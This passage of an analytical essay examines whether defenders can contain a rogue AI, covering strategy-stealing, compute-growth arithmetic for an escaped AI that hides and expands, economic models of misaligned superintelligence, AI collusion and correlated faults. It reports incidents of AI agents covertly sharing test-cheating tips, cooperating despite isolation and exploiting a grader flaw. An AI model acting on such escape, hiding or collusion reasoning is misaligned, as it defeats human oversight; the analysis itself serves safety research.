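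### Kokotajlo's answers

Replying to Buterin in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), who leads the AI Futures Project, agrees that real events would probably be messier than the scenario, more like a war than a single decisive strike. He also agrees that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could defeat any particular plan, including one that relied on biological weapons, if it prepared carefully. But no such rival exists in the scenario. Humanity never learns to make AI loyal to anyone, so the personal AI that Buterin wants to put on everyone's devices would not be loyal either. Barak also faces the problem of who would build the defenses, though he at least assumes that most of the powerful AI is aligned.

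Kokotajlo prefers to decide case by case whether to rely on armor. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because it isn't feasible to give everyone body armor and make all violence impossible. For superintelligence, he thinks the best strategy is to make sure the most powerful AIs at any given time are aligned, and that it may be acceptable for weaker ones not to be. Barak's position is similar, and the two disagree mainly about whether the most powerful AIs will in fact be aligned.

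Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, objected that people rarely build defenses in advance. He asked why, if defensive AI naturally stays ahead, nobody had built an AI that could talk people out of chatbot-induced psychosis before such cases appeared. He added that even COVID-19 had not led to massive investment in defenses against the next pandemic. Buterin's filters and lamps already exist, but most buildings lack them, which supports Yudkowsky's objection. Buterin can reply that AI will make such defenses far cheaper to install, but somebody still has to decide to install them.

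Kokotajlo also fears that aligned AIs six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would lose, since the stronger AI could think of a strategy they had missed or sabotage their defenses. Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, thought the delay would matter little, because both a takeover and the defenses against it would take years of physical construction. His point is good if the attacker has as much to build as the defenders. But six months could be decisive if the AI needed only one laboratory and the defenders needed filters in every large building.

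## Can a rogue AI outgrow the defenders?

So far we have assumed that both sides' resources are fixed. A rogue AI with a ten-thousandth of the world's compute is then fairly easy to contain, even if the offense-defense ratio k is 100. But if the AI keeps doubling its compute while the defenders' resources stay the same, the defenders will lose their advantage even if no one invents a new weapon. Containment therefore depends on each side's growth rate as well as its current resources.

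### The strategy-stealing assumption

The best-known argument that an early lead would last comes from Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Christiano assumes that whatever a misaligned AI does to gain influence over the long-run future, humans with equal resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much. If the AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans with aligned AI control the other 99 percent, the humans can be divided into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. Under Christiano's assumption, each group should end up with about as much influence as the AI, so humans as a whole should keep about 99 percent.

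The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In tic-tac-toe, an extra mark never hurts the player who made it. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could open anywhere, then follow that strategy as if they were the second player, making an arbitrary move whenever it called for a square they had already marked. Both players would then always win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

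The proof works without anyone knowing what the strategy would be. Christiano likewise assumes only that the defenders have some option at least as good as copying a rogue AI, and he isn't advising them to copy it. If the AI gets rich by fraud, for example, they will do better to freeze its accounts than to commit fraud themselves.

Even if the assumption is true, it only keeps shares of power roughly constant. A rogue AI that always held 1 percent of power would still be too strong for everyone else if k were 100. The assumption rules out the case where the defenders start with enough power and later fall behind.

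### Where copying fails

Christiano lists many exceptions, beginning with alignment. If nobody can build aligned AI that is as capable as misaligned AI, the rogue AI thinks better than its opponents, and they can't copy that advantage.

Another exception is that humans are fragile. An AI can threaten to kill people with a pathogen, but people can't make an equivalent threat against software that has backups. According to the AI researcher David Krueger, Christiano is optimistic that in the worst case an aligned AI could put humans "on ice" by uploading their minds to a computer until the fighting ended. Krueger thinks this sounds dodgy. The plan would also give up the social order that Barak hopes to preserve.

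People also spend much of what they have on living well now, while an AI might reinvest everything. Christiano suggests counting only what people devote to the long term. If that is a fifth of their resources, the humans in his example start about 20 times as strong as the AI instead of 99 times. But if they leave that fifth invested, it can grow as fast as the AI's resources do. He therefore expects the AI to get only a one-time advantage. The cryptographer Wei Dai objected in the comments that even a one-time advantage could make humanity lose much of the future's value.

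Wei Dai's more serious objection was that an AI that defers to its user will also respect the user's mistakes, and one likely mistake is to reject a good plan because it is too complicated to follow. Christiano replied that he was thinking of broad instructions, such as to make money and ensure that the user stays in control of the profits, rather than specific ones, such as to start a car company. Such broad instructions would let the defenders use plans as clever as the rogue's. But the defenders would have to approve plans they couldn't check themselves, so they would need to trust their AI a great deal.

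In the same discussion, Christiano added an exception that he thought probably belonged in the original post. Some people may give their resources to a misaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. The AI's share then grows even if those who resist it make no strategic mistakes.

Secrecy is a further problem for the defenders. If a rogue AI plans to kill everyone in a single strike, the equivalent move for the defenders is to destroy it first, and they have more than enough force to do so. But they need to know that the rogue exists and where it is running, while the rogue can find them without such difficulty.

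### How long would it take to catch up?

If copying fails, the rogue may grow faster than everyone else. Suppose it starts with 0.1 percent of the world's resources and doubles them every 3 months, while the rest of the world doubles its resources every 12. The rogue then gains three doublings a year on the rest of the world, or one every 4 months. The rest of the world starts about a thousand times larger, which is about ten doublings, so the rogue catches up in about 40 months. By then, the rest of the world's resources have grown about tenfold and the rogue's about ten-thousandfold.

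In general, if the world starts R times as large as the rogue, the time to parity is

t = log₂(R) / (1/r − 1/w),

where r is the rogue's doubling time and w is the world's. If r is not shorter than w, the rogue never catches up. For a rogue that starts with 0.1 percent:

| Rogue doubles every | World doubles every 12 months | World doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.3 years | 4.4 years |
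| 6 months | 10 years | 35 years |
| 9 months | 30 years | never |

A rogue AI that doubles every 6 months grows fourfold a year, which would be exceptionally fast for any company. It would still need ten years to catch up with a world that doubles every 12 months, and the defenders would have many chances to find it in that time.

But containment can fail well before parity, because the defenders need more than k times the rogue's compute (D > kA). If they use 20 percent of the world's compute for defense and k is 10, the rogue becomes too strong to contain when it reaches 2 percent. In the original example, this takes about 17 months. If k is 100, the limit is 0.2 percent, and the rogue's share has to double only once, which takes 4 months.

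Finding the rogue early helps a great deal, even if the defenders can't eliminate it. Suppose they find it once a year and destroy nine-tenths of what it has. The rogue grows eightfold relative to the world between raids, so overall it slowly shrinks. If they raid it only every two years, it grows 64-fold in between and soon becomes dangerous. A raid every three years would be enough against a rogue that doubles every 6 months.

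Assuming a constant doubling time probably understates a rogue AI's early growth and overstates its later growth. A rogue AI on one server might reach ten servers in days. But as it grew, it would have to outbid large companies for chips or take them from owners who would notice.

### Hiding and growing

The forum post *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* gives the main reason to expect slow growth. An escaped AI has to hide, improve itself, and gather money, allies and compute, and the post argues that each task interferes with the others. Large training runs and chip purchases make the AI easier to notice. If it stays quiet, rival AIs improve while it doesn't. It could alternate between hiding and growing, but that takes longer than working openly. The post compares a rogue AI to a startup that also has to conceal its owners and its real purpose.

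Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, so the rogue in the example, with 0.1 percent, would have about 20,000. After a year of doubling every 3 months, it would have 320,000, slightly more than the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent Colossus 1 and part of a second data center. A year later the rogue would have about 5 million, roughly as much as Google owned at the end of 2025. If it used as much power per unit of computing as OpenAI does, it would need more than 5 gigawatts of electricity. Newer chips would need less, but it is still very hard to see how an AI could hide anything so large.

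One reader of *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* replied that large training runs are easy to keep secret, since nobody outside Safe Superintelligence or Thinking Machines, two AI startups, knows the details of theirs. The author answered that the companies renting out the data centers presumably know who their customers are. Both are partly right. The startups hide what they are training, but not that they exist or who runs them. But a rogue AI with 20,000 chips could go unnoticed, much as Nvidia was unable for a time to find about 50,000 Megaspeed chips. It might stay hidden at that size, but hiding would be much harder after it had doubled two or three times.

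The AI might also get stronger without more chips by finding better ways to train and run itself, which landlords and power companies wouldn't notice. But AI research depends on experiments, which use compute, and a rogue with a thousandth of the world's supply could run far fewer of them than its rivals. It would also face its own alignment problem, because a more capable successor might not share its aims.

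Between 2023 and 2025, researchers tested whether language models could copy themselves to another machine, rent servers and earn money to pay for them. Early models failed at most of these steps, but later ones managed many. These tests are weak evidence about whether a rogue AI could keep doubling its computing power, because making one more copy on a rented server is much easier than growing from 20,000 chips to 320,000 while people are looking for it.

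### The exercise that ended in defeat

Krueger took part in the Washington scenario exercise, based on *AI 2027*, in which a worldwide shutdown left a rogue AI hiding on a few computers. The players included well-known AI thinkers and former government officials. Krueger calls the episode the biggest warning the players could have hoped for, but they still judged that they had lost. They expected the AI to recover by hacking, by manipulating people, or in some way they hadn't thought of.

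This seems too pessimistic under the growth example's assumptions. A rogue AI running on a few computers with 20 advanced chips in total would have about a millionth of the world's AI compute. Even if its compute doubled every 3 months and the world's doubled every 12, it would need more than six years to catch up.

But the calculation assumes that defenders can use the rest of the world's compute, and the players had switched it off. This made the rogue smaller, but Krueger points out that they had also unplugged all the AIs that might have competed with it. Their D, measured in running AI, was therefore close to zero, so they had lost the power asymmetry that was supposed to contain the rogue. An AI on a few computers may have been the most capable one left.

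The calculation leaves out one advantage of a shutdown. When nobody is supposed to be running AI, any busy data center is suspicious, and a rogue AI can't pass for an ordinary customer. The players could have used that time to search for it, but this plan is unattractive because they would have been looking for software far cleverer than themselves without any AI to help.

Krueger is unsure what would have happened if other AIs had still been running. He suspects they would have needed a lot of freedom to fight at the rogue's speed. AIs that only followed simple, predictable orders might lose to it, but putting AI in charge of the whole war effort would hand over much of the power people were trying to keep. He also asks whether humanity would have to keep building stronger AI forever in case a rogue was still hiding. The growth formula suggests it wouldn't, provided the defenders could keep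 the rogue's growth slow. Krueger thinks Christiano avoids the difficulty by assuming a perfectly aligned AI that never has to worry about its own creations going rogue.

### Who holds the compute?

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This concentration could make a rogue AI easier to find, because a handful of companies could check who is using most of the world's AI chips. But they rent out much of what they own, so they may not know what runs on it.

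Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Much of the rest did work such as recommending posts and advertisements, which is neutral in Barak's terms.

The world's compute is also growing faster than in the 12-month example. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that it has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, which is why the table has a 7-month column. But growth may be slowing. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that continued, the world's total compute would eventually grow at the same rate. A rogue AI that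 doubled every 3 months would then need just under four years to reach parity from 0.1 percent.

An organization that sells AI can get rich very quickly. Anthropic's revenue came close to doubling every 3 months in 2025, when it grew about tenfold, or doubled every 3.6 months. In the first quarter of 2026 its annualized revenue more than tripled, from $9 billion to $30 billion, though Epoch AI considers that pace almost certainly unsustainable. Turning the money into computing power takes longer. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and a fourfold yearly increase means doubling every 6 months. Anthropic grew this fast with famous investors and public contracts with Amazon and Google, and a fugitive AI would have neither.

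An actor that grows faster than the rest of the world is much more dangerous if it starts out large. Epoch AI imagines two leading companies that together hold 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. They would double their share in about two and a half years and hold around 80 percent within five. At the same growth rates, a rogue AI that started with 0.1 percent would need about 24 years to reach parity. A rapid takeover is therefore easier to imagine for a misaligned AI inside a leading firm than for one hiding outside.

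### How far behind would a rogue be?

A rogue AI's strength depends on its quality as well as its compute. It might be a stolen copy of the best model in the world, or it could start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models by their scores on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, matched a score that a publicly available proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. For the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, the lag was 177 days. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true gaps could be larger.

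Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, measured by the length of the tasks that models can complete about half the time. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model can. This lead is small compared with the thousandfold advantage in compute in the growth example. A rogue AI could also keep up by downloading each new open model, without paying for a large training run, but this would never put it ahead of the companies whose progress it was following.

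Those companies are now moving faster. The evaluation group METR studied Anthropic from the inside for eleven weeks and estimated that it was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

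The size of the acceleration is uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and the estimate was only 1.4 times when it included models from other developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But the finding surprised some well-informed people. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

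METR's estimate makes it more plausible that a rogue AI could grow quickly through better software, the kind of growth it could best hide. But Anthropic achieved its speedup with human researchers and billions of dollars' worth of compute. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. A model that escaped in October 2026 would have left behind the people it needed to improve. This dependence may not last, since researchers told METR of early signs that AI could soon make such contributions unaided. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work of building better AI, less than a year away.

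Faster progress also makes each month of delay matter more. If the length of task that closed models can handle took half as long to double as Mozilla measured, a lag of 4.4 months would mean a gap of about 3 times instead of 1.74. A rogue AI relying on downloaded models would then be weaker relative to the leaders, though no further behind in time. But the same arithmetic supports Kokotajlo's fear of a misaligned AI that is six months ahead of everyone else, because its lead would grow from a factor of about 2 to about 4.5.

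## Would misaligned AIs keep one another in check?

Barak's argument assumes that most of the powerful AI is on humanity's side. A more ambitious kind of argument, such as Roko's about the cat food company, doesn't assume that any of it is. If many misaligned AIs compete, each may have selfish reasons to treat people tolerably. It may want something people produce or depend on rules that also protect people.

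### Thompson's model

Henry Thompson (2025), an economist at the University of Mississippi, works out the first of these reasons in detail in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*. He imagines a superintelligence that wants to make as many paperclips as it can and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own, so it can buy or steal it. If a government can punish theft harshly enough, and punishing costs less than tolerating the theft, the AI is better off buying. This starting point is close to containment by superior power. Thompson then removes people's protections in the model one at a time.

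First he makes the AI too strong for any government to punish, but gives it equally strong rivals that each control their own area. The AI can't rob its rivals. People can move their production to a rival's area, and their rule is to leave for good if the AI ever takes everything.

The AI then has two plans to compare. Let S be what it gains in the first period by taking everything, and s what it gains in each later period, once people have left. Let T be what it gains in every period if it takes a moderate share and people stay. Thompson assumes that S is larger than T and T is larger than s. Finally, let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the AI's patience, meaning how much a unit of zinc in the next period is worth to it now. Taking everything is worth

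S + δs / (1 − δ),

while taking a moderate share forever is worth T / (1 − δ). The AI therefore restrains itself if

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).

Suppose S is 100, T is 60 and s is 20. The AI restrains itself if δ is at least 0.5. With a δ of 0.9, it gets 600 from restraint and 280 from robbery. With a δ of 0.3, it gets about 86 from restraint and 109 from robbery.

Thompson next considers an AI with no rivals. People can no longer leave, but those who have lost everything have little reason to keep producing, so robbery still reduces the AI's later income to s. The inequality is unchanged, but people now depend entirely on the AI's patience. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because software can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. He compares it to an autocrat who taxes his subjects instead of looting them, an idea he takes from the economist Mancur Olson.

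In the last case, the AI has no long-term stake in people. For example, many AIs might have insecure claims to the same zinc, so that each gets only one chance to take it. Thompson borrows a solution from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People produce only enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal, and an AI that wants more has to pay in advance. It will pay if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. If the zinc is worth 50 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 20, it will pay as long as it values a unit received on delivery at least 0.4 times as much as a unit received now.

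Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. But he accepts that each one makes people worse off. He applies the second to slavery, where a patient AI would feed, educate and care for its slaves if that increased their output. The model is therefore about survival and gives no reason to think that people would stay in control.

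Rivals give people somewhere to go, but the model leaves out that they also give each AI a reason to take what it can while it still holds its territory. Suppose an AI with a δ of 0.9 has an even chance in each period of losing its territory to a rival. It should then act as if δ were 0.45, which in the example is just low enough to make robbery worthwhile.

### If AIs don't need human labor

Thompson's result depends on T being larger than s, which means that people who keep something are worth more to the AI than people who have lost everything. That assumption is reasonable if the zinc comes from human work. But an AI that could seize the mines and run them with its own machines would lose much less by robbing people.

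Suppose robbery now leaves the AI with 80 in each later period instead of 20. The required δ becomes 40/20, or 2, but δ can't exceed 1. At a δ of 0.9, restraint is still worth 600, but robbery is worth 820. Patience no longer protects people, because a patient AI puts a high value on the years when it will run the mines itself. The other protections also fail, because a rival has no reason to welcome refugees whose work it doesn't need, and people can't bargain by refusing to work.

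Thompson's answer is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. An AI might be better than people at making zinc but still leave that work to them, because it has more valuable uses for its computing power, such as designing nanomachines. The principle is sound, but it doesn't guarantee that people would earn enough to live on. If a simple machine can do a miner's job for a dollar a day, the AI won't pay a miner more than that. The miner also takes up land and energy that the AI could use for something else.

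Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, though it might harm people through pollution, in which case they could pay it to stop. But it's hard to see what they would pay with, and an AI that doesn't need human labor might still want the land, power stations and chips that humans own.

### Hanson's shared law

In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson compares humanity's future to choosing a foreign country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer and care little whether the locals share their values. They mainly want the locals to obey the law and respect their property. Hanson thinks people will be in the same position once robots are vastly more capable than humans. Even if the robots don't need human workers, humans can live comfortably on what they own in a very rich world, as long as the robots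 keep the peace with them by the same law that they use among themselves.

In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson adds that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace among people who look, talk and act very differently. The parties need to know what behavior to expect from one another and to speak languages they can translate, but they don't need to share values.

This argument is weakest in assuming that the AIs' law would also cover humans. Even Roko concedes that it might not. Hanson is right only if robbing humans would put the AIs' own property at risk. It might, since an AI that sees others rob the weakest owners could worry that it will be robbed next, especially if newer AIs are overtaking it. Human and AI property might also become so entangled, through shares and debts, that nobody could cancel the human claims without disrupting the AIs' claims too. Both reasons are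 more convincing if AIs inherit today's law than if they write their own.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* argues that even fairly weak law could protect human property, as long as it really covers humans, because AIs could rent property instead of stealing it. Suppose a farmer makes 10 a year from land on which an AI could make 100. Without the option to rent, robbery would pay if it cost the AI less than 90 a year, and this limit would rise as AI became more productive. But if the farmer would rent out the land for 20 a year, the law would only have to make robbery cost more than 20.

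It would do less for people who own nothing but their ability to work. Hanson himself lists being outbid by the rich among the fears that remain even when peace holds.

### When would humans and AIs fight?

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Simon Goldstein (2025) studies AIs with roughly human-level power whose goals conflict with people's. He uses the bargaining model of war, in which two sides divide resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, the winner takes everything except a share d, which the war destroys. An AI with a chance p of winning can therefore expect p(1 − d) from war, and humans can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, each side expects 0.4 from war, so any deal that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both than fighting.

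Wars happen anyway, and Goldstein thinks the usual causes would be especially strong between humans and AIs. One cause is disagreement about who would win. If the AI puts its chances at 80 percent and humans put theirs at 70 percent, the AI wants at least 0.64 of what is at stake and humans want at least 0.56, which together exceed the whole. Such disagreements are likely because AI abilities are hard to measure and there have been no earlier wars of this kind.

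Another cause of war is a shift in power. If the AI has a 30 percent chance of winning now but will have an 80 percent chance later, what humans can expect from war falls from 0.56 to 0.16. Humans therefore have a reason to attack early, and an AI that expects this has a reason to strike first. A promise by the AI not to use its future strength would help if humans believed it, but they would have little reason to.

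A war might also be hard to limit once it began. Human armies sometimes spare civilians partly so that the enemy will spare theirs. An AI may have no civilians or cities to protect, and its data centers may be inside human cities.

Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities better, capping their growth, and perhaps giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, so that humans and AIs would have a border to respect. He and the law professor Peter Salib also want AIs to have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue. Salib defends this proposal in the AXRP podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025). Trade gives an AI more to lose by fighting, but only if people have something it wants to buy, as in Thompson's model.

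Goldstein says that his analysis doesn't apply to AI dramatically stronger than humans, just as it doesn't apply to people who step on anthills. Under the formula, if AIs had a 99 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1 percent of the resources, they could expect 98 percent from fighting, so humans could bargain for at most 2 percent. Two evenly matched AIs, meanwhile, would have good reason to make a deal with each other. The same model can therefore predict lasting peace among AIs and almost nothing for humans. Two percent of a very rich world might still pay for Hanson's retirement, but only if the AIs kept to the deal as humans grew weaker still.

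### Rivals who cooperate against outsiders

Thompson acknowledges that people lose the option of exit if the AIs collude. Yudkowsky expects that twenty superintelligences with different aims would naturally cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. He thinks they could reason reliably about one another's code and so make deals they trusted, which people could not do.

Kokotajlo has used colonial history to make a similar point against Hanson. The European powers often fought one another, yet they divided much of the world more or less peacefully. At a conference in Berlin in 1884 and 1885, they agreed on rules for claiming African territory, without any African ruler present. Thirty years later, several of them were at war with each other. An African king would have been disastrously wrong to expect the treaties and alliances that protected European states to protect his own state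 too.

Colonial rivalry sometimes helped the weaker side. Siam, now Thailand, lost a good deal of territory to Britain and France but stayed independent, partly because both powers wanted a buffer between their colonies. People would need to be similarly useful to rival AIs to benefit from their rivalry, and this would get harder as the AIs grew stronger.

Two AIs that each want to control the whole universe still share an interest in not being switched off, although some people argue that such rivals have no more reason to side with one another than with humans. If humans might switch both of them off, each AI would prefer an even chance of winning later to no chance at all. If humans can't switch them off, humans aren't much use as allies. Kokotajlo adds that an AI could win human support with false promises and get rid of its supporters once the war was over.

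Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more hopeful about coalitions. They suppose that each new AI has a one-in-ten chance of being aligned. A single ruling AI would then have a one-in-ten chance of being on humanity's side, whereas in a large population of AIs, about a tenth would be. This is a fair argument for preferring many AIs to one, but it assumes that some are aligned and that similar training doesn't give them all the same fault. Even then, the aligned tenth might lose to the rest.

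Hanson found it plausible that AIs would become powerful, but not that they would naturally unite against people. Humans build AIs and fit them into a human society, where each starts out working for a particular person or organization, whereas colonial armies did not start out working for the people they conquered.

Kokotajlo answered with a story about Atlantis, an island whose cliffs make invasion impossible. From 1500 on, the islanders hire Europeans as servants, craftsmen and entrepreneurs, but their own laws forbid them to learn how European technology works. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy. Kokotajlo finds it very implausible that the islanders would still be in charge, even though every European came by invitation. The story is a good argument against the idea that a gradual and peaceful start guarantees a good ending. But it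 assumes that the Europeans stay loyal to one another rather than to their employers, and Hanson doubts that AIs would do the same.

### Can people prevent collusion?

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks AI safety researchers have been too quick to assume that AIs would collude. He argues that collusion is easiest among a few similar AIs that communicate freely, deal with one another repeatedly and can succeed even if some refuse to take part. Designers can make collusion harder, he says, by using many systems with different training, information and goals, letting them communicate only through narrow channels, and giving them one task at a time. Some systems would propose answers and others would look for errors, and any one of the critics could expose a deception. Drexler returned to the subject in "AI Safety Without Trusting AI", a January 2025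 essay in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*.

If ten AI auditors each have an independent 20 percent chance of reporting a plot, it goes unreported about 11 percent of the time. With fifty auditors, it goes unreported about once in 70,000 times. But if the fifty are copies of one model and all react the same way, it goes unreported 80 percent of the time. Drexler accepts that for some purposes people should treat copies as a single source of information.

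Drexler claims that some arrangements would prevent collusion, which is a good answer to anyone who says that superintelligences would always collude. But he has in mind systems that answer questions for people who control what each system sees. The AIs in Thompson's model control territory and talk to whomever they like, and nobody assigns them roles. They also don't need to be unanimous. If fifteen of twenty AIs are strong enough to dispossess humanity, the other five can't prevent it by refusing to join.

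Yudkowsky has granted that people might get fairly weak AIs not to cooperate with one another, but he asks how people could use these AIs to protect themselves from stronger ones a few months later. Drexler replied that the weaker systems could help design and build defenses early, while defenders can still gather enormous physical resources and keep them from future adversaries. He would thus use rivalry among untrusted AIs to build superior power. This is much more plausible than relying on rivalry alone, but people would have to start while they were still in charge.

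In March 2026, Barak wrote that models showed no very significant collusion. But later that year, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's agents had turned a little-used programming site into a message board, where they shared tips for cheating on tests. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, in another incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another cooperated, partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

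These agents were trying to pass tests, and most of them had similar goals, so the incidents are weak evidence about how superintelligent rivals would behave. They do show that AIs may find ways to communicate that their developers didn't intend, which is a problem for any plan that depends on keeping communication channels narrow. Better technology could also make deals among AIs easier. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* discusses tools for looking inside AI systems, which might let AIs verify one another's commitments. It is still unclear how much the number and similarity of AIs affect collusion, and the Cooperative AI Foundation lists this among the questions it would like to fund research on.

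A Google DeepMind experiment, which Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 472*, provides evidence for both sides. The researchers gave 100 agents, all running the same model, 71 math problems and told them not to cheat. After the group solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. Nine agents used the flaw readily, and five more hesitated but joined in because honest work was losing to cheating. Another 24 refused and raised the alarm, while 62 never noticed.

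Even copies of one model did not act as a bloc, which supports Drexler's argument. But competition pushed some honest agents into cheating. The whistleblowers failed to stop the cheating because they had no power to remove the false proofs and nobody was reading their reports at the time.

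## Can the defenders trust their own AI systems?

Rivalry among misaligned AIs doesn't reliably protect people, so containment needs a large amount of AI that really is on humanity's side. Defenders facing a superintelligence will want the strongest AI they can get. Critics therefore object that superior power doesn't remove the alignment problem, because people would most need to align the defenders' own AI, which is likely to be among the most capable and the hardest to check.

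Defenders can tolerate the defection of only a small share of their AI systems, because compute that turns against them weakens the defense and strengthens the attack. Even with no rogue AI outside, containment fails once the share of their compute that defects reaches 1/(k + 1), where k is the offense-defense ratio. That is about 9 percent at k = 10 and just under 1 percent at k = 100. An AI that merely stops working does less harm, because it weakens the defense without strengthening the attack. In the earlier example, where defenders with 20 percent of the world's compute faced rogue AIs with 1 percent, containment failed if a twentieth of the defenders' compute defected, but it would have held if almost half had merely stopped working.

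### Are the strongest systems the likeliest to be misaligned?

In the online discussion of Barak's essay, one critic argued that misaligned AI is easier to build than aligned AI. Companies that work on alignment will move somewhat more slowly and give up some performance, the critic reasoned, so the most powerful systems at any given time will be misaligned. If that is right, defenders who just buy the strongest AI on the market are selecting for misalignment.

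Barak answered that alignment will be crucial to making AI useful, which gives companies a commercial reason to spend more on it. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* he treats safety as one of an AI's capabilities and expects it to matter more to customers as AI systems act more on their own. For example, a business would stop paying for an AI bookkeeper that stole from it. But he warns in the same essay that markets take time to adapt.

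The critic replied that an AI hiding its aims would seem very useful until it was too late, and might even be more useful than an AI with some harmless quirk, because being helpful is a good way to get power. Another participant added that such an AI might do excellent work in every field except safety research. Barak's argument is convincing for faults that customers can notice. But customers can't punish well-hidden faults, and these are the ones that could turn a defending AI into an attacker.

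### Ten systems with the same fault

Defenders could protect themselves by using many AI systems, so that a few bad ones don't matter. This works poorly if the systems have correlated misalignment, meaning that many have the same hidden fault because they share a model, data or training methods. One commenter on *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* expected AIs to be far more alike than people are, since the most powerful AI can copy itself, and expected different AIs to go wrong for the same reason. Another replied that one company's systems would probably share values but that different companies' systems would not.

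Suppose defenders have ten AI systems, each with a 5 percent chance of a hidden fault, and act on the majority's advice. If the faults are independent, the chance that six or more systems are faulty is about 3 in a million. If all ten systems share any fault, the chance of a faulty majority is 5 percent, the same as the chance that a single system is faulty.

Partly shared faults are almost as bad as fully shared ones. If 1 percentage point of each system's risk comes from a common cause that affects all ten, a majority of the systems will be faulty about 1 percent of the time. That is more than 3,000 times as often as if their faults were independent, and adding more systems won't reduce it.

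A majority isn't always enough, though. Advisers can outvote a faulty colleague, but if the systems have to fight one another, what matters is how much compute turns. With equal systems, no outside rogue and a k of 10, the chance that too much compute turns is:

| Number of systems | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 percent | 5 percent |
| 100 | 2.8 percent | 5 percent |
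| 1,000 | less than one in a million | 5 percent |

With only ten systems, independence makes things worse, because a single defector takes a tenth of the compute and the defenders can withstand losing only an eleventh. Independence helps in a fight only if there are many systems and each is fairly reliable. If k were 100, even a defense with a thousand independent systems would almost certainly fail, since on average 5 percent of them would be faulty and the defenders could not withstand losing even 1 percent.

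### Do different companies' models fail independently?

Researchers can't yet measure hidden aims well, but they can measure whether models make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one of the 1,000 items. These nine were all wrong on 51. Kohli calculates how many independent votes such a panel is worth as

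n / (1 + (n − 1)φ),

where n is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on math problems. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems (5.2 percent), more than twice the rate the pairwise correlations predicted.

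Many safety plans have one model check another, and the danger there is that both accept the same false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, this happens with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

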